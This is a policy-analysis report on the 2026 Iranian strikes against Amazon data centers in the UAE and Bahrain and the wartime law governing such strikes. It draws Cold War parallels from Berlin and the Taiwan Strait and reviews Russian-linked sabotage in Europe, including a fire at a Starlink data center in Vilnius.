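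The same day, a news outlet linked to the IRGC published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Six belonged to IBM, five each to Amazon and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The list may have been partly a response to the strike on the bank, but the first attacks on Amazon can't have been, since they came ten days earlier.

Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain operations again in late March. On March 31 the IRGC threatened 18 companies, almost all of them American, and said it would start attacking them the next day. It told the companies' employees to leave work immediately and accused American technology and AI companies of being the main force in designing and tracking targets for assassination, as Engadget's *Iran threatens imminent attacks on US tech companies in the Middle East* reported.

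On April 1 an Iranian strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, the Bahraini telecommunications company that manages Amazon's systems in the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company facility but didn't name the company.

The evidence for an attack on Oracle is much weaker. The IRGC said on April 2 that it had struck an Oracle data center in Dubai, but Dubai's government called the reports fake news. Two days later, debris from an intercepted weapon fell on the facade of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business district. The city's media office said this was a minor incident with no injuries, according to The Tribune's *UAE*. The building suffered some damage, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed a hit on an Oracle data center.

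Iran also threatened in April to destroy the unfinished Stargate UAE campus. A ceasefire that month stopped the main fighting, but a June agreement between the United States and Iran collapsed within days, and fighting resumed in July. On July 21 the IRGC said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, in retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so customers would not have noticed another strike.

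By October the heavy fighting had died down again, though the war had not formally ended. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if the fighting resumed, as reported in Associated Press' *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Two Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Tehran had detailed plans to attack undersea cables, and one said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. The global effect of such attacks might be small, because less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026).

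Rezaei repeated the threat to data centers in an interview with CNN on November 30. He said that if the United States resumed its attacks, Iran would strike the data centers American companies were building in the region and set off "the greatest economic crisis of the century," worse than the crash of 1929 (Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*). He also said Iran had a list of American economic targets there, according to TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026).

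Stephen N R (2026) pointed out in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei gave no evidence that Iran could do anything on this scale, and that the United States should have about half of the global data center market by 2030. The March attacks give a rough idea of the economic effect. They disabled most of Amazon's cloud capacity in two countries, but AWS's revenue still reached a record annual rate of $169 billion in the following quarter. The unfinished AI campuses involve far more investment than those cloud sites, so losing them would alarm investors more, but a second Great Depression seems very unlikely.

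### Why the spare sites did not help

AWS divides its data centers into regions, and each region into availability zones. The UAE region had three zones. Each zone has one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, and is far enough from the others that a fire or power failure in one shouldn't affect the rest. A customer that spreads its work over several zones can keep running if one fails.

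This design works well if zones fail independently. If each has a 1 percent chance of a long outage in a given year, the chance that at least two of the three have one in the same year is about 0.03 percent, or once in roughly 3,400 years. But an enemy can attack all three on the same night. If each attack has a 50 percent chance of success, at least two zones fail half the time.

Iran's first strikes disabled two of Amazon's three availability zones in the United Arab Emirates. The third kept working, but some of its services depended on the damaged zones. In Bahrain, the March 1 strike affected only one facility. By September, the damage there extended to several zones, which was more than Amazon had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

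Customers' data would have been safer with copies on another continent. Amazon urged customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia, but many government agencies, banks and hospitals couldn't legally do so because data residency rules required them to keep their data in the country. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that these organizations had to wait out the failure. Governments often adopt such rules to keep control of sensitive data, but here the rules made the data more likely to be lost.

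Amazon's repair estimates grew quickly. On March 2 it expected the Bahrain site to need at least a day. On April 30 it said that neither region could support customers' applications and that repairs would take several more months. On September 15, 198 days after the first strikes, it gave up on restoring the data and other resources that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. By then, most customers had rebuilt their operations elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. Amazon was still replacing the damaged equipment and, according to StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*, recovering resources in the other two Emirati zones.

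Saudi Aramco, by comparison, restored its oil production within three weeks of the 2019 attack. But data center repairs would probably be faster than Amazon's, perhaps much faster, after a single attack that did not lead to war. Amazon told employees in an internal message in early April to give both regions lower priority, according to *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026). A company has little reason to install expensive servers where more missiles may land.

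Amazon gave customers about $150 million in credits, which its insurance didn't cover, according to Yahoo Finance's *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers*. That looks small for Amazon, since AWS takes in as much in about eight hours at its second-quarter rate. The figure doesn't include damage to buildings and servers, and customers had losses of their own.

### What Iran was trying to achieve

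According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a paper from the London defense research institute RUSI, it is highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose, since its drones were accurate enough and a data center is a large target. The paper gives three explanations for the strikes, which could all be true.

One explanation for the attacks is that Iran wanted to harm the Gulf states and the United States. The Gulf states had worked hard to present themselves as a safe, neutral place to invest, and attacks on data centers damage that image. The attacks also used up scarce air defense missiles. Hitting a Chinese data center in the region, such as one of Alibaba's, might have scared investors just as much, but attacking American companies also threatened President Trump's economic record, because American technology companies drive much of the growth in the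 US stock market.

Iran may also have wanted to hinder American or Israeli military operations, or to learn which ones depended on the cloud. RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew whether either country's forces used these data centers, so Iran can't have been confident of achieving much. The remaining explanation is that Iran wanted disruption for its own sake, since people notice a war when they can't use their bank or order food.

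Iran's later threats best fit the explanation about costs. Stargate UAE was half-built and ran no military software or banking apps, so threatening it makes sense mainly as a threat to the money invested in it. The threats also pressured Gulf governments to restrain Washington.

Iran's Fars News Agency said that the IRGC attacked the Bahrain site to find out what role such centers played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Amazon declined to comment. The claim has some basis, because the American military does use Amazon's cloud. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in the Iran campaign.

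Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) asserts that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data at the time. That may be true of Amazon's cloud as a whole, but there is no public evidence that the damaged buildings processed targeting data. The Pentagon generally requires contractors to store its data in the United States or on its own premises unless an official approves an exception. According to Just Security, if the military used the Gulf sites at all, it was more likely to run AI there than to store data, because a nearby data center responds faster.

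Responsible Statecraft's political argument is more convincing. To get American chips, the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to phase out Huawei equipment and give up Chinese technology platforms. G42 then became one of only two non-American companies on the IRGC's list of 18 companies.

### When a shared data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict binds every side equally, whoever started the war. It forbids attacks on civilian objects and permits attacks on military objectives. According to Just Security, a data center can become a military objective only if its current or planned use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

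A data center is a lawful target only if that particular building serves the military or is about to, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon isn't enough. A center that runs targeting software would qualify, but one that holds only personnel files for civilian park rangers would not. Soldiers' pay records, like those at Bank Sepah, seem to fall somewhere in between. If the United States carried out the strike on Bank Sepah, it would have trouble arguing that an enemy must not attack data centers.

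An attacker in doubt about a building's use must generally treat it as civilian. Iran's stated reason therefore weakens its case, because a military has to establish what a building is for before attacking it. Doubt will be common in practice. RUSI notes that the big cloud companies don't publish client lists or say where each client's data is, and that work can move between sites almost seamlessly.

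If Iran had known of real military use, though, the entire building could have become a military objective under the dominant legal view, as an expert told The Intercept. The expected harm to civilians would still have to be proportionate to the military advantage, but lawyers disagree about which harm to count. For example, a building might have 100 servers, of which 5 run targeting software and 95 serve banks and hospitals. The United States and Israel hold that the building is a single object, so the loss of the 95 civilian servers doesn't count. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that this loss does count, and that the attacker must also consider less destructive means, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone. Under either view, the attacker must take into account any foreseeable deaths of patients caused by their hospital losing its systems.

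The American position would thus make it easier for an enemy to justify destroying an American data center in an allied country. A small amount of military work could be enough, as long as the enemy knew about it.

If the military can switch to a backup of its data elsewhere, destroying one building gains the attacker less. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that lawyers should ignore backups when they assess whether the attack offers a definite advantage. Just Security agrees that a backup doesn't make the building civilian, but would weigh the smaller advantage against the harm to civilians, so good backups could make an attack unlawful.

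The defending side also has a duty to take feasible precautions to protect the civilians under its control, and UNIDIR asks whether this might require separate buildings for military and civilian computing. CSIS doubts that countries like Iran or Russia would heed such legal distinctions. Even if CSIS is right, the law could affect how much other governments support the United States if it retaliates.

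### What Washington said and did

The clearest official American response came on March 31, after the IRGC threatened the 18 companies. An unnamed White House official said the military was prepared to stop Iranian attacks and cited a 90 percent drop in missile and drone launches (Bose, 2026, *US ready to thwart Iran attacks after IRGC threats to American firms*).

That promise covered intercepting weapons but not punishing Iran for hitting a data center. It also left room for many attacks. Asia Times had counted at least 1,220 missiles and drones in the first two days of the war, about 610 a day, and 10 percent of that is about 61 a day. The strike on Batelco came the next day.

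The United States doesn't seem to have retaliated for the attacks on the data centers in particular, although this is hard to judge because it was already bombing Iran for other reasons. It made no public promise to treat data centers differently from other property. The State Department didn't respond when Reuters asked in October about the planned attacks on cables.

Emily Harding of CSIS proposed a much stronger policy in March. She wanted Washington to announce that it would view an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, without naming the companies. She also wanted it to respond with decisive force the first time a rival tested the policy. Washington does not appear to have adopted the idea, so rivals still have little basis for judging how the United States would respond to such an attack in peacetime.

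### What a rival could learn from it

Iran's attacks confirmed, at least for the Gulf, the weak-link argument's premise that an attacker can disable data centers in an allied country. By late March the UAE had intercepted at least 2,100 Iranian drones and missiles, according to CSIS's *Visualizing Iran's Escalation Strategy* (2026), but two direct hits still disabled most of a cloud region. Iran is very close to the UAE, however, and reaching a site in Japan or Germany would be a different problem.

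We can learn much less from the attacks about American frontier AI, because they hit ordinary cloud sites. There is also no clear sign that the attacks won Iran any concessions. Washington agreed to a ceasefire in April, but Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which probably influenced that decision far more than the attacks on data centers did.

The attacks also can't show that a rival would rather hit a host country than the United States. American forces had already begun bombing Iran, and Iran could not have attacked a data center in Virginia as it did those in the UAE.

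The pauses in the war are more informative, and they suggest that the prospect of retaliation does restrain attacks on foreign data centers, even without a specific American promise to protect them. All the reported strikes on American data centers, confirmed or not, came during heavy fighting in March, at the start of April and in July. In October and November, when Iran could again hope to avoid American bombing, it threatened to strike the data centers if the United States attacked again, treating them as hostages in Schelling's sense. But the pauses were short, and Iran may have been saving its missiles or waiting for the campuses to become more valuable.

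## How have rivals tested American commitments in small steps?

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and China repeatedly tested American promises to Berlin and Taiwan with steps they hoped were too small to start a war. They made limited gains, such as the Berlin Wall and a few small islands, but never took West Berlin or Taiwan. A rival at peace with the United States might use similarly small steps against data centers in allied countries. The comparison is imperfect because a company can rebuild a data center elsewhere, so losing one might not look like a defeat.

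### Cutting a promise into slices

Salami tactics achieve a goal through a series of steps, each too small to provoke a strong response. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the name goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted that he had got his rivals to cut off ever-larger parts of their own party like slices of salami.

Schelling illustrated the method of testing commitments in small steps with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Governments have the same problem because they can't define their commitments in full detail. No state goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't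 operate, and usually nobody knows exactly where that is. A rival can look for the threshold by, for example, stopping a convoy and calling it a mistake if the other side protests. If there is no protest, the rival does it again, and the stop becomes a precedent.

The attacker's calculation from earlier helps explain why small steps can work. Suppose that the attacker would lose 30 from retaliation, and that one large attack would gain it 10 but carry a 50 percent chance of retaliation. The expected loss is 15, which is more than the gain. Now suppose the attacker splits the attack into five steps, each gaining 2 and carrying a 5 percent chance of retaliation. The expected loss from each step is 1.5, which is less than the gain, and the chance of retaliation at some point in the series is only about 23 percent.

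The method depends on the defender judging each step by itself. If the defender takes earlier steps into account, so that the chance of retaliation rises to 10 percent at the second step, the expected loss from that step is 3 and the attacker should stop after the first. Attackers can also misjudge how much the defender will tolerate. Schelling thought the Soviets made this mistake in Cuba before the missile crisis of 1962, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident meant to stay below the threshold for an American response.

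### Taking something without asking for it

A fait accompli is a quick gain that leaves the other side to choose between accepting it and starting a fight to reverse it. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 land grabs of this kind between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a state obtained territory by threats. This suggests that states that want a piece of land usually take it without first demanding it. The count doesn't give a success rate for threats, because it leaves out the ones that achieved nothing.

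Altman's 2026 book covers 175 attempts at conquest from 1918 to 2024, according to Dartmouth's Dickey Center. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, states have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, though some misjudged the response and ended up in one anyway. In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman calls a miscalculated Russian or Chinese fait accompli probably the most likely path to war with either country. A critic in War on the Rocks sees little evidence that America's adversaries are planning such moves against it.

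Alexander George and Richard Smoke studied eleven crises between 1948 and 1962 in which American deterrence failed at least in part. They found that challengers get around a deterrent threat in three ways, which *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (Levy 2008) summarizes. A challenger chooses among them mainly according to how firm it thinks the commitment is.

| Method | View of the commitment | What the challenger does | Example |
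|---|---|---|---|
| Fait accompli | Weak | Takes the prize quickly | Germany in the Rhineland, 1936 |
| Limited probe | Unclear | Starts a small crisis that it can call off, to make the defender show what it will do | China in the Taiwan Strait, 1954–55; the Berlin Wall, 1961 |
| Controlled pressure | Firm | Uses a local advantage to convince the defender that its options are few and dangerous | The Berlin blockade, 1948 |

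In nearly all of the eleven crises, deterrence failed gradually. That gave the defender time to strengthen its position, but it also let the challenger learn from each response. George and Smoke found that challengers cared a lot about whether they could control a risk. They could accept a dangerous move if they were confident they could back out when the danger grew.

### Berlin: a blockade, an ultimatum and a wall

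After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a sector of Berlin, which lay 110 miles inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Soviets began their pressure at the end of March 1948 by demanding to inspect Western military trains to the city. The American commander, General Lucius Clay, refused, stopped the trains and supplied the roughly 6,000 Western troops by air, as PBS recounts. On June 24 the Soviets blockaded the city.

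Schelling compared a blockade to a landlord who shuts off a tenant's water instead of throwing him out. Nobody gets hurt on the first day, and the second day is not much worse, so there is never an obvious moment to fight. The Western allies lacked the ground forces to break the Soviet blockade of Berlin, but the Soviets had guaranteed them air corridors to the city. On June 26 American transport planes flew in 80 tons of cargo for some two million people. Thirty-one Americans died in crashes during the airlift. By the end of September 1949 it had delivered 2.3 million tons, or about 5,000 tons a day, according to the Air Force Historical Support Division's *1949 - The Berlin Airlift*.

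Soviet forces harassed the planes with searchlights and occasional gunfire near the corridors but did not attack them. Stopping the airlift would have meant shooting down unarmed planes and quite possibly starting a war. The Soviets therefore had what Schelling, borrowing a term from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. They had meant the blockade to put the West in that position, since the West could reopen the roads only by force. The Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949.

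Nine years later, the Soviets tried a threat. By the fall of 1958, about 10,000 East Germans a month were fleeing to West Berlin. On November 10, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said the time had come for East Germany to control access to the city. Four days later, Soviet personnel held three American army trucks on the highway outside Berlin for eight and a half hours. NATO's top commander wanted to send a test convoy and, if necessary, rescue it by force, but President Eisenhower suspended all convoys while he consulted the allies.

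The Soviet ultimatum of November 27 gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin and let it become a demilitarized "free city," according to the AlliiertenMuseum's *The Second Berlin Crisis 1958 to 1962*. If they refused, the Soviet Union would give East Germany control of the access routes to the city.

George and Smoke (1974), in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, describe Khrushchev's 1958 Berlin ultimatum as "designing around" the American threat. Washington had prepared for an invasion or another blockade, but the Soviets only sent a letter. It implied violence only after six months, and its wording was vague enough that Khrushchev could call the mere start of negotiations a success. The Soviets could also hope to split the alliance. The 1948 blockade had united it, but months of worrying about another might set its members quarreling. The West offered some concessions,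 which the Soviets declined, apparently hoping for better ones. The deadline then passed almost unnoticed. George and Smoke conclude that the United States deterred any physical move against Berlin but couldn't deter the threat of one, and even with hindsight they find it hard to say what would have deterred that threat.

The CIA's *Berlin Crisis Chronology* (1961) records that Khrushchev renewed the ultimatum when he met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. Kennedy replied on July 25 in a televised speech, *Report on the Berlin Crisis* (1961). He asked Congress for another $3.2 billion for the armed forces and for an army of about a million men, up from 875,000. He also warned that Berlin's location did not make it a tempting target, because Americans could not separate its safety "from our own." In Schelling's terms, he was trying to make the American promise to defend a foreign city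 as credible as a promise to defend California.

But Kennedy's pledge covered only the Western presence in West Berlin, access to it and the freedom of its people. He promised nothing about the border between the city's eastern and western sectors. The Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961* argues that this let Khrushchev conclude he was free to do almost anything on his own side, and that the message may have been decisive. Less than three weeks after the pledge, on August 13, East Germany closed the border.

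The speech probably mattered less than that. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him a few days afterward that the East Germans had always had the power to close the border and were bound to do it sooner or later, according to The History Reader's *President Kennedy and the Berlin Wall*. Few people would have believed a promise to keep the border open, because keeping that promise would have required Western troops to act inside the Soviet sector.

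The East Germans put up barbed wire first and replaced it with concrete when nobody removed it, which fits the idea of a probe. Kennedy privately said that "a Wall is a hell of a lot better than a war." He called 148,000 reservists and National Guardsmen to active duty, according to Prologue Magazine. He also sent about 1,500 more soldiers down the highway to West Berlin, and the Soviets let them through.

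Besides serving as a tripwire, the garrison limited how the Soviets could take the city. According to George and Smoke, Western planners wanted it to be just large enough that a quick seizure would require a large and unmistakable military attack, rather than a small raid or a coup by supposed local rebels. The garrison had much less effect on steps that avoided it, and the Soviets took three: a blockade of the roads, a letter and a wall on their own side of the line.

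### The Taiwan Strait: islands that nobody had quite promised to defend

When Chiang Kai-shek's government fled to Taiwan in 1949, it kept several small islands just off the mainland. The best known is Quemoy, now usually called Kinmen, a few miles from the Chinese port of Xiamen. Chinese artillery began shelling it in September 1954. That December the United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores. The treaty would cover other territory only by later agreement.

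In January 1955, Chinese forces captured Yijiangshan, an island about 200 miles north of Taiwan. Congress then authorized Eisenhower to protect Taiwan, the Pescadores and "related positions," without specifying which positions. In February, the US Navy helped Chiang evacuate the Tachen Islands, close to Yijiangshan, and China occupied them. China had learned that the Americans would not fight for the most distant islands, but it still didn't know whether they would fight for Quemoy.

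Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, kept that question open on purpose. They announced that their response to an attack on Quemoy would depend on whether it seemed to be part of an attack on Taiwan. Chiang limited their options by moving many of his best troops to the island. Evacuating them under fire would have been very hard, so Washington had little choice but to help him hold it. Schelling thought this move was shrewd from Chiang's point of view.

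On August 23, 1958, China began a much heavier bombardment, which threatened to starve the garrison out. American warships escorted Chiang's supply vessels to a point three miles from Quemoy, where Washington considered Chinese waters to begin, and the vessels went the rest of the way alone. Mao Zedong ordered his gunners not to fire on American ships. The gunners could still shell the boats that were unloading, so the escorts gave less protection than the airlift had, but enough supplies got through. China paused the shelling in October, then resumed it on alternate days and continued, with diminishing force, until 1979.

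By then, Beijing may no longer have been trying to take Quemoy. Schelling suspected that it enjoyed the discomfort it was causing. Washington might have liked to drop its commitment, but withdrawing under shelling would have looked like a retreat.

In the crisis of 1995–96, China used missile launches to put political pressure on Taiwan. The American defense treaty with Taiwan had lapsed after the United States recognized the government in Beijing, and American officials deliberately left open whether they would fight for the island. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in the summer of 1995, after its president, Lee Teng-hui, visited the United States. It fired more in March 1996, close to Taiwan's two main ports, just before the first direct presidential election. The United States moved two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Lee won 54 percent of the vote, and the missiles may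 have helped him. China took no territory and made no gain in the election, but afterward it invested heavily in submarines and missiles that could keep carriers away. These weapons are now central to its plans for a war over Taiwan.

### Which defenses held

The United States lost least where it could keep supplying a place without firing first. The airlift and the naval escorts both depended on a route that the opponent could close only by attacking Americans, and both times it chose not to. They also required spare planes, ships and crews, and patience, since each kept a place supplied for months without ending the dispute.

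The record on ambiguity is less clear. The islands that fell in 1955 were ones the treaty didn't name, which suggests that vagueness invites probes. But a precise promise can show a rival what it may safely do, as Kennedy's perhaps did, and Altman warns in his slides that a clear declaration is no panacea. Quemoy survived two crises under a deliberately vague commitment. Levy cites experiments in which people would rather bet on known odds than on unknown ones, so a rival that can't calculate the risk may be more cautious than one that knows it is high. Schelling similarly advised governments with vague commitments to build a reputation for occasionally overreacting. But Chiang's troops and the American escorts probably did more to protect Quemoy than the vagueness did, since the Tachens were lost under much the same vague commitment.

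Dulles took another approach, deciding early which peripheral parts of a commitment did not matter. The day before the 1958 ultimatum, he said he could accept East German officials at the Berlin checkpoints as "agents" of the Soviet Union, so long as traffic kept moving. George and Smoke credit him with separating what the United States could give up from what it couldn't. They fault the administration for not also restating, after Khrushchev's speech, that it would defend the city, which it could have done with practically no drawbacks.

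Nuclear threats had greater drawbacks. In March 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet." The shelling of Quemoy stopped that spring, and historians still disagree about whether the threat was the reason. But China decided during the same crisis to build its own bomb, and it tested one in 1964. In Berlin, the American threat became less credible as the Soviet arsenal grew. From 1957, Khrushchev could argue that the threat was empty because any nuclear war would destroy the West too. By 1961 Kennedy was asking for "a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action." A nuclear threat to protect a data center would be even less believable.

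### Would small steps work against data centers?

West Berlin had about two million inhabitants, and its surrender would have shaken every government that relied on American protection. A data center houses only its staff, and its owner can move the work to other sites and rebuild, possibly in another country. A rival therefore has less prestige to gain from attacking one, and a president faces less pressure to respond.

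These two effects work in opposite directions, and if they are equally strong, the attacker's decision doesn't change. In the earlier example of a site in a host country, the gain was 2 and the expected loss was 9, so the attack was not worthwhile. Halving the gain and the chance of retaliation reduces these figures to 1 and 4.5, and the attack is still not worthwhile. The decision therefore depends on which falls further, and that depends on the rival's motive. If the rival wants to humiliate the United States, the gain may fall as much as the risk does. If it fears American AI, it gains as much as ever from attacking the chips, while the lack of a population still makes retaliation less likely. A rival with this second motive therefore has more to gain from a series of small attacks.

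A rival attacking data centers in small steps would face another difficulty. China kept the Tachen Islands and could build on that gain with every later step, but new compute would replace what the rival destroyed. To stop the world's AI compute from growing, the rival would have to destroy about 5 percent of it every three weeks, and no government would mistake that for a series of minor incidents.

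Salami tactics could still wear down the willingness to build data centers. If each attack in a host country went unanswered because the damage was modest, insurers and lenders might eventually withdraw from the country, even though no single attack would have justified a war. The problem would be worse because companies can easily move the work elsewhere. Moving servers to Ohio would let the United States carry on without firing a shot, as the Berlin airlift did, but the airlift kept West Berlin supplied, while a company that moves its servers leaves the host country.

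Washington also partly chooses how much a place matters to it. West Berlin was a military liability, and it became a symbol largely because the West had held on to it through the blockade. Quemoy mattered mainly because Chiang had put an army there and Washington had hinted that it might defend the island. A president could give a data center the same importance by pledging to defend it. Emily Harding's proposed pledge to critical American companies would cover many such buildings at once. It might deter some attacks, but it would also give rivals many small targets to harass, each of which would be awkward for Washington to abandon.

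Pledges have limits, however. In *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, a review of George and Smoke's book, Jervis (1979) argued that a state's own interest in what is at stake matters more than early deterrence theorists had thought. By that reasoning, a rival would take a pledge to defend a data center more seriously if the site trained frontier models than if it stored personal photos.

A target's low value would not rule out an attack made for show. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) found that the material value of small territories largely fails to explain why states have fought over them since 1945. More often, those responsible wanted to be seen seizing the territory, and the attempts often stemmed from officers' career ambitions. A burning building with a famous American company's name on it would attract attention. But an attacker who wants credit has to admit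 responsibility, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

Of George and Smoke's three methods, the fait accompli fits attacks on data centers worst, because the attacker ends up holding nothing that the United States would have to fight to recover. Controlled pressure fits better. Iran's threats in the fall of 2026 against unfinished Gulf campuses resembled Khrushchev's letter in that they were easy to make, left the violence for later and gave investors and host governments time to worry. A missile is poorly suited to a limited probe, because the attacker can't undo the strike or plausibly call it an accident. A fire or a damaged cable is much easier to disown, and Europe has had a number of both in recent years.

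## Could sabotage in Europe wear down protection without a war?

Sabotage could make American data centers in Europe more expensive to insure and finance, but it probably wouldn't drive them out. Researchers have linked Russia to hundreds of incidents elsewhere in Europe since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and NATO has not treated any of them as an armed attack. European governments have kept helping Ukraine despite these incidents, and nobody has shown that Russia is systematically attacking data centers.

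Strategists call such actions gray-zone attacks, meaning hostile, often deniable acts too limited to clearly count as armed attack. European officials more often call them "hybrid." *Tracking the hybrid threats linked to Russia across Europe* (Flannery and Lopez Garrido, 2026) notes that this word has no single agreed definition.

### Counting the incidents

Counts differ widely because researchers require different amounts of evidence. CSIS's *Russia’s Shadow War Against the West* found that Russian attacks in Europe nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, to 34. Lanchès and Rekawek (2026), in *Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, list 151 cases over four years for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT). They include foiled plots but exclude cases they can't "confidently" attribute to Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia linked to 151 hybrid warfare operations in Europe since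 2022* (2026). The risk firm Dragonfly counts more than 800 incidents, including those only potentially linked to Russia, as Cole (2026) reports in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Russian attacks in Europe | 2024 | 34 |
| ICCT | Cases confidently attributed to Russia | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 |
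| Dragonfly | Incidents potentially linked to Russia | February 2022 to August 2026 | More than 800 |
| German security agencies | Suspected sabotage attempts in Germany | 2025 | 320 |

The trend is uncertain for the same reason. CSIS counted only four cases in the first half of 2025, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). But the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) recorded waves of 55 incidents from November 2024 through March 2025 and 61 from September through December 2025. The IISS found that sabotage rose 16 percent in the year to September 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026).

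The incidents also became more violent. Arson attacks doubled to 14, and incidents with explosives rose from four to 11. Arson's share of all recorded incidents rose from 7 to 16 percent, which implies that the total fell from about 100 to about 90. Russia may therefore be behind somewhat fewer incidents, but more of them are dangerous.

Dragonfly reports a steeper rise of 62 percent from a year earlier, to 194 incidents in the first eight months of 2026. Over a third of these involved stray military drones from the war in Ukraine, which may not be sabotage. Without them, fewer than 130 incidents remain.

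Most of the targets have some connection to Ukraine's war effort. In the year to September 2026, 28 percent of the incidents in the IISS count were confirmed attacks on the arms industry, 22 percent on transport and 7 percent on energy. Much of Ukraine's equipment passes through Germany and Poland, which have been the main targets since 2022. Courts have confirmed some of the Russian links. In October 2025 a British judge sentenced a man to 17 years in prison for organizing an arson attack on a London warehouse that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. He had acted on behalf of Russia's Wagner Group.

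### Broken cables in the Baltic

Damage to cables and pipelines in the Baltic Sea is the best-known part of the record and among the hardest to attribute to Russia. Investigators linked four incidents to the anchors of passing ships.

| Date | Damage | Ship | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A gas pipeline and telecom cables | *Newnew Polar Bear* | China said the ship caused the damage by accident in a storm |
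| November 2024 | Two telecom cables | *Yi Peng 3* | Swedish investigators couldn't tell whether it was deliberate |
| December 2024 | A power cable and four telecom cables | *Eagle S* | A Finnish court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction |
| January 2025 | A telecom cable between Latvia and Sweden | *Vezhen* | Swedish prosecutors ruled out sabotage |

The *Eagle S*, a tanker carrying Russian oil, looked like the strongest case. It had dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometers, and Finnish police boarded it within hours. Prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, who blamed faulty equipment. But in October 2025 a Helsinki court held that, because the damage was outside Finland's territorial waters, only the Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, or the officers' home countries could try them. The court did not rule on whether they had acted deliberately, and the prosecutors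 appealed. The damaged power cable was out of service for about six months, though nobody lost electricity.

Many of these cases could plausibly have been accidents, because 150 to 200 cable faults occur worldwide every year, mostly from fishing and anchors. Some of the damage was certainly deliberate, as the Reuters report *Sweden Tells Energy Sector to Raise Security, but Faces no Specific Threat* (Insurance Journal, 2026) notes. The most striking example is the destruction of the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, for which German prosecutors suspect a group of Ukrainians.

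### A fire at a data center

On October 18, 2026, a fire broke out on the grounds of a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania. The American company SpaceX rents space there for its Starlink satellite network, which Ukraine's forces use. A security guard quickly put the fire out, and Starlink kept working, according to The Insider's *Lithuanian police connect Starlink arson attacks in three EU countries* (2026). A Lithuanian official said in Daily Baltic's *Police investigate attempted arson of Starlink equipment in Vilnius* (2026) that a more successful attack would probably have caused some disruption, but other stations were available. The company had received a warning a day or two earlier, according to BNS's *NKVC vadovas* (2026).

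German police arrested two suspects five days later. Bulgaria accuses the same men of a fire that destroyed three Starlink antennas near Sofia, and Lithuanian police connect them to the people behind a similar fire in Poland. Lithuania's prime minister called the Vilnius attack part of Russia's hybrid warfare, but by the end of October investigators had not established the motive. If Russia ordered it, the target was a communications link to Ukraine that happened to be at a data center. American ownership evidently did not deter the attackers.

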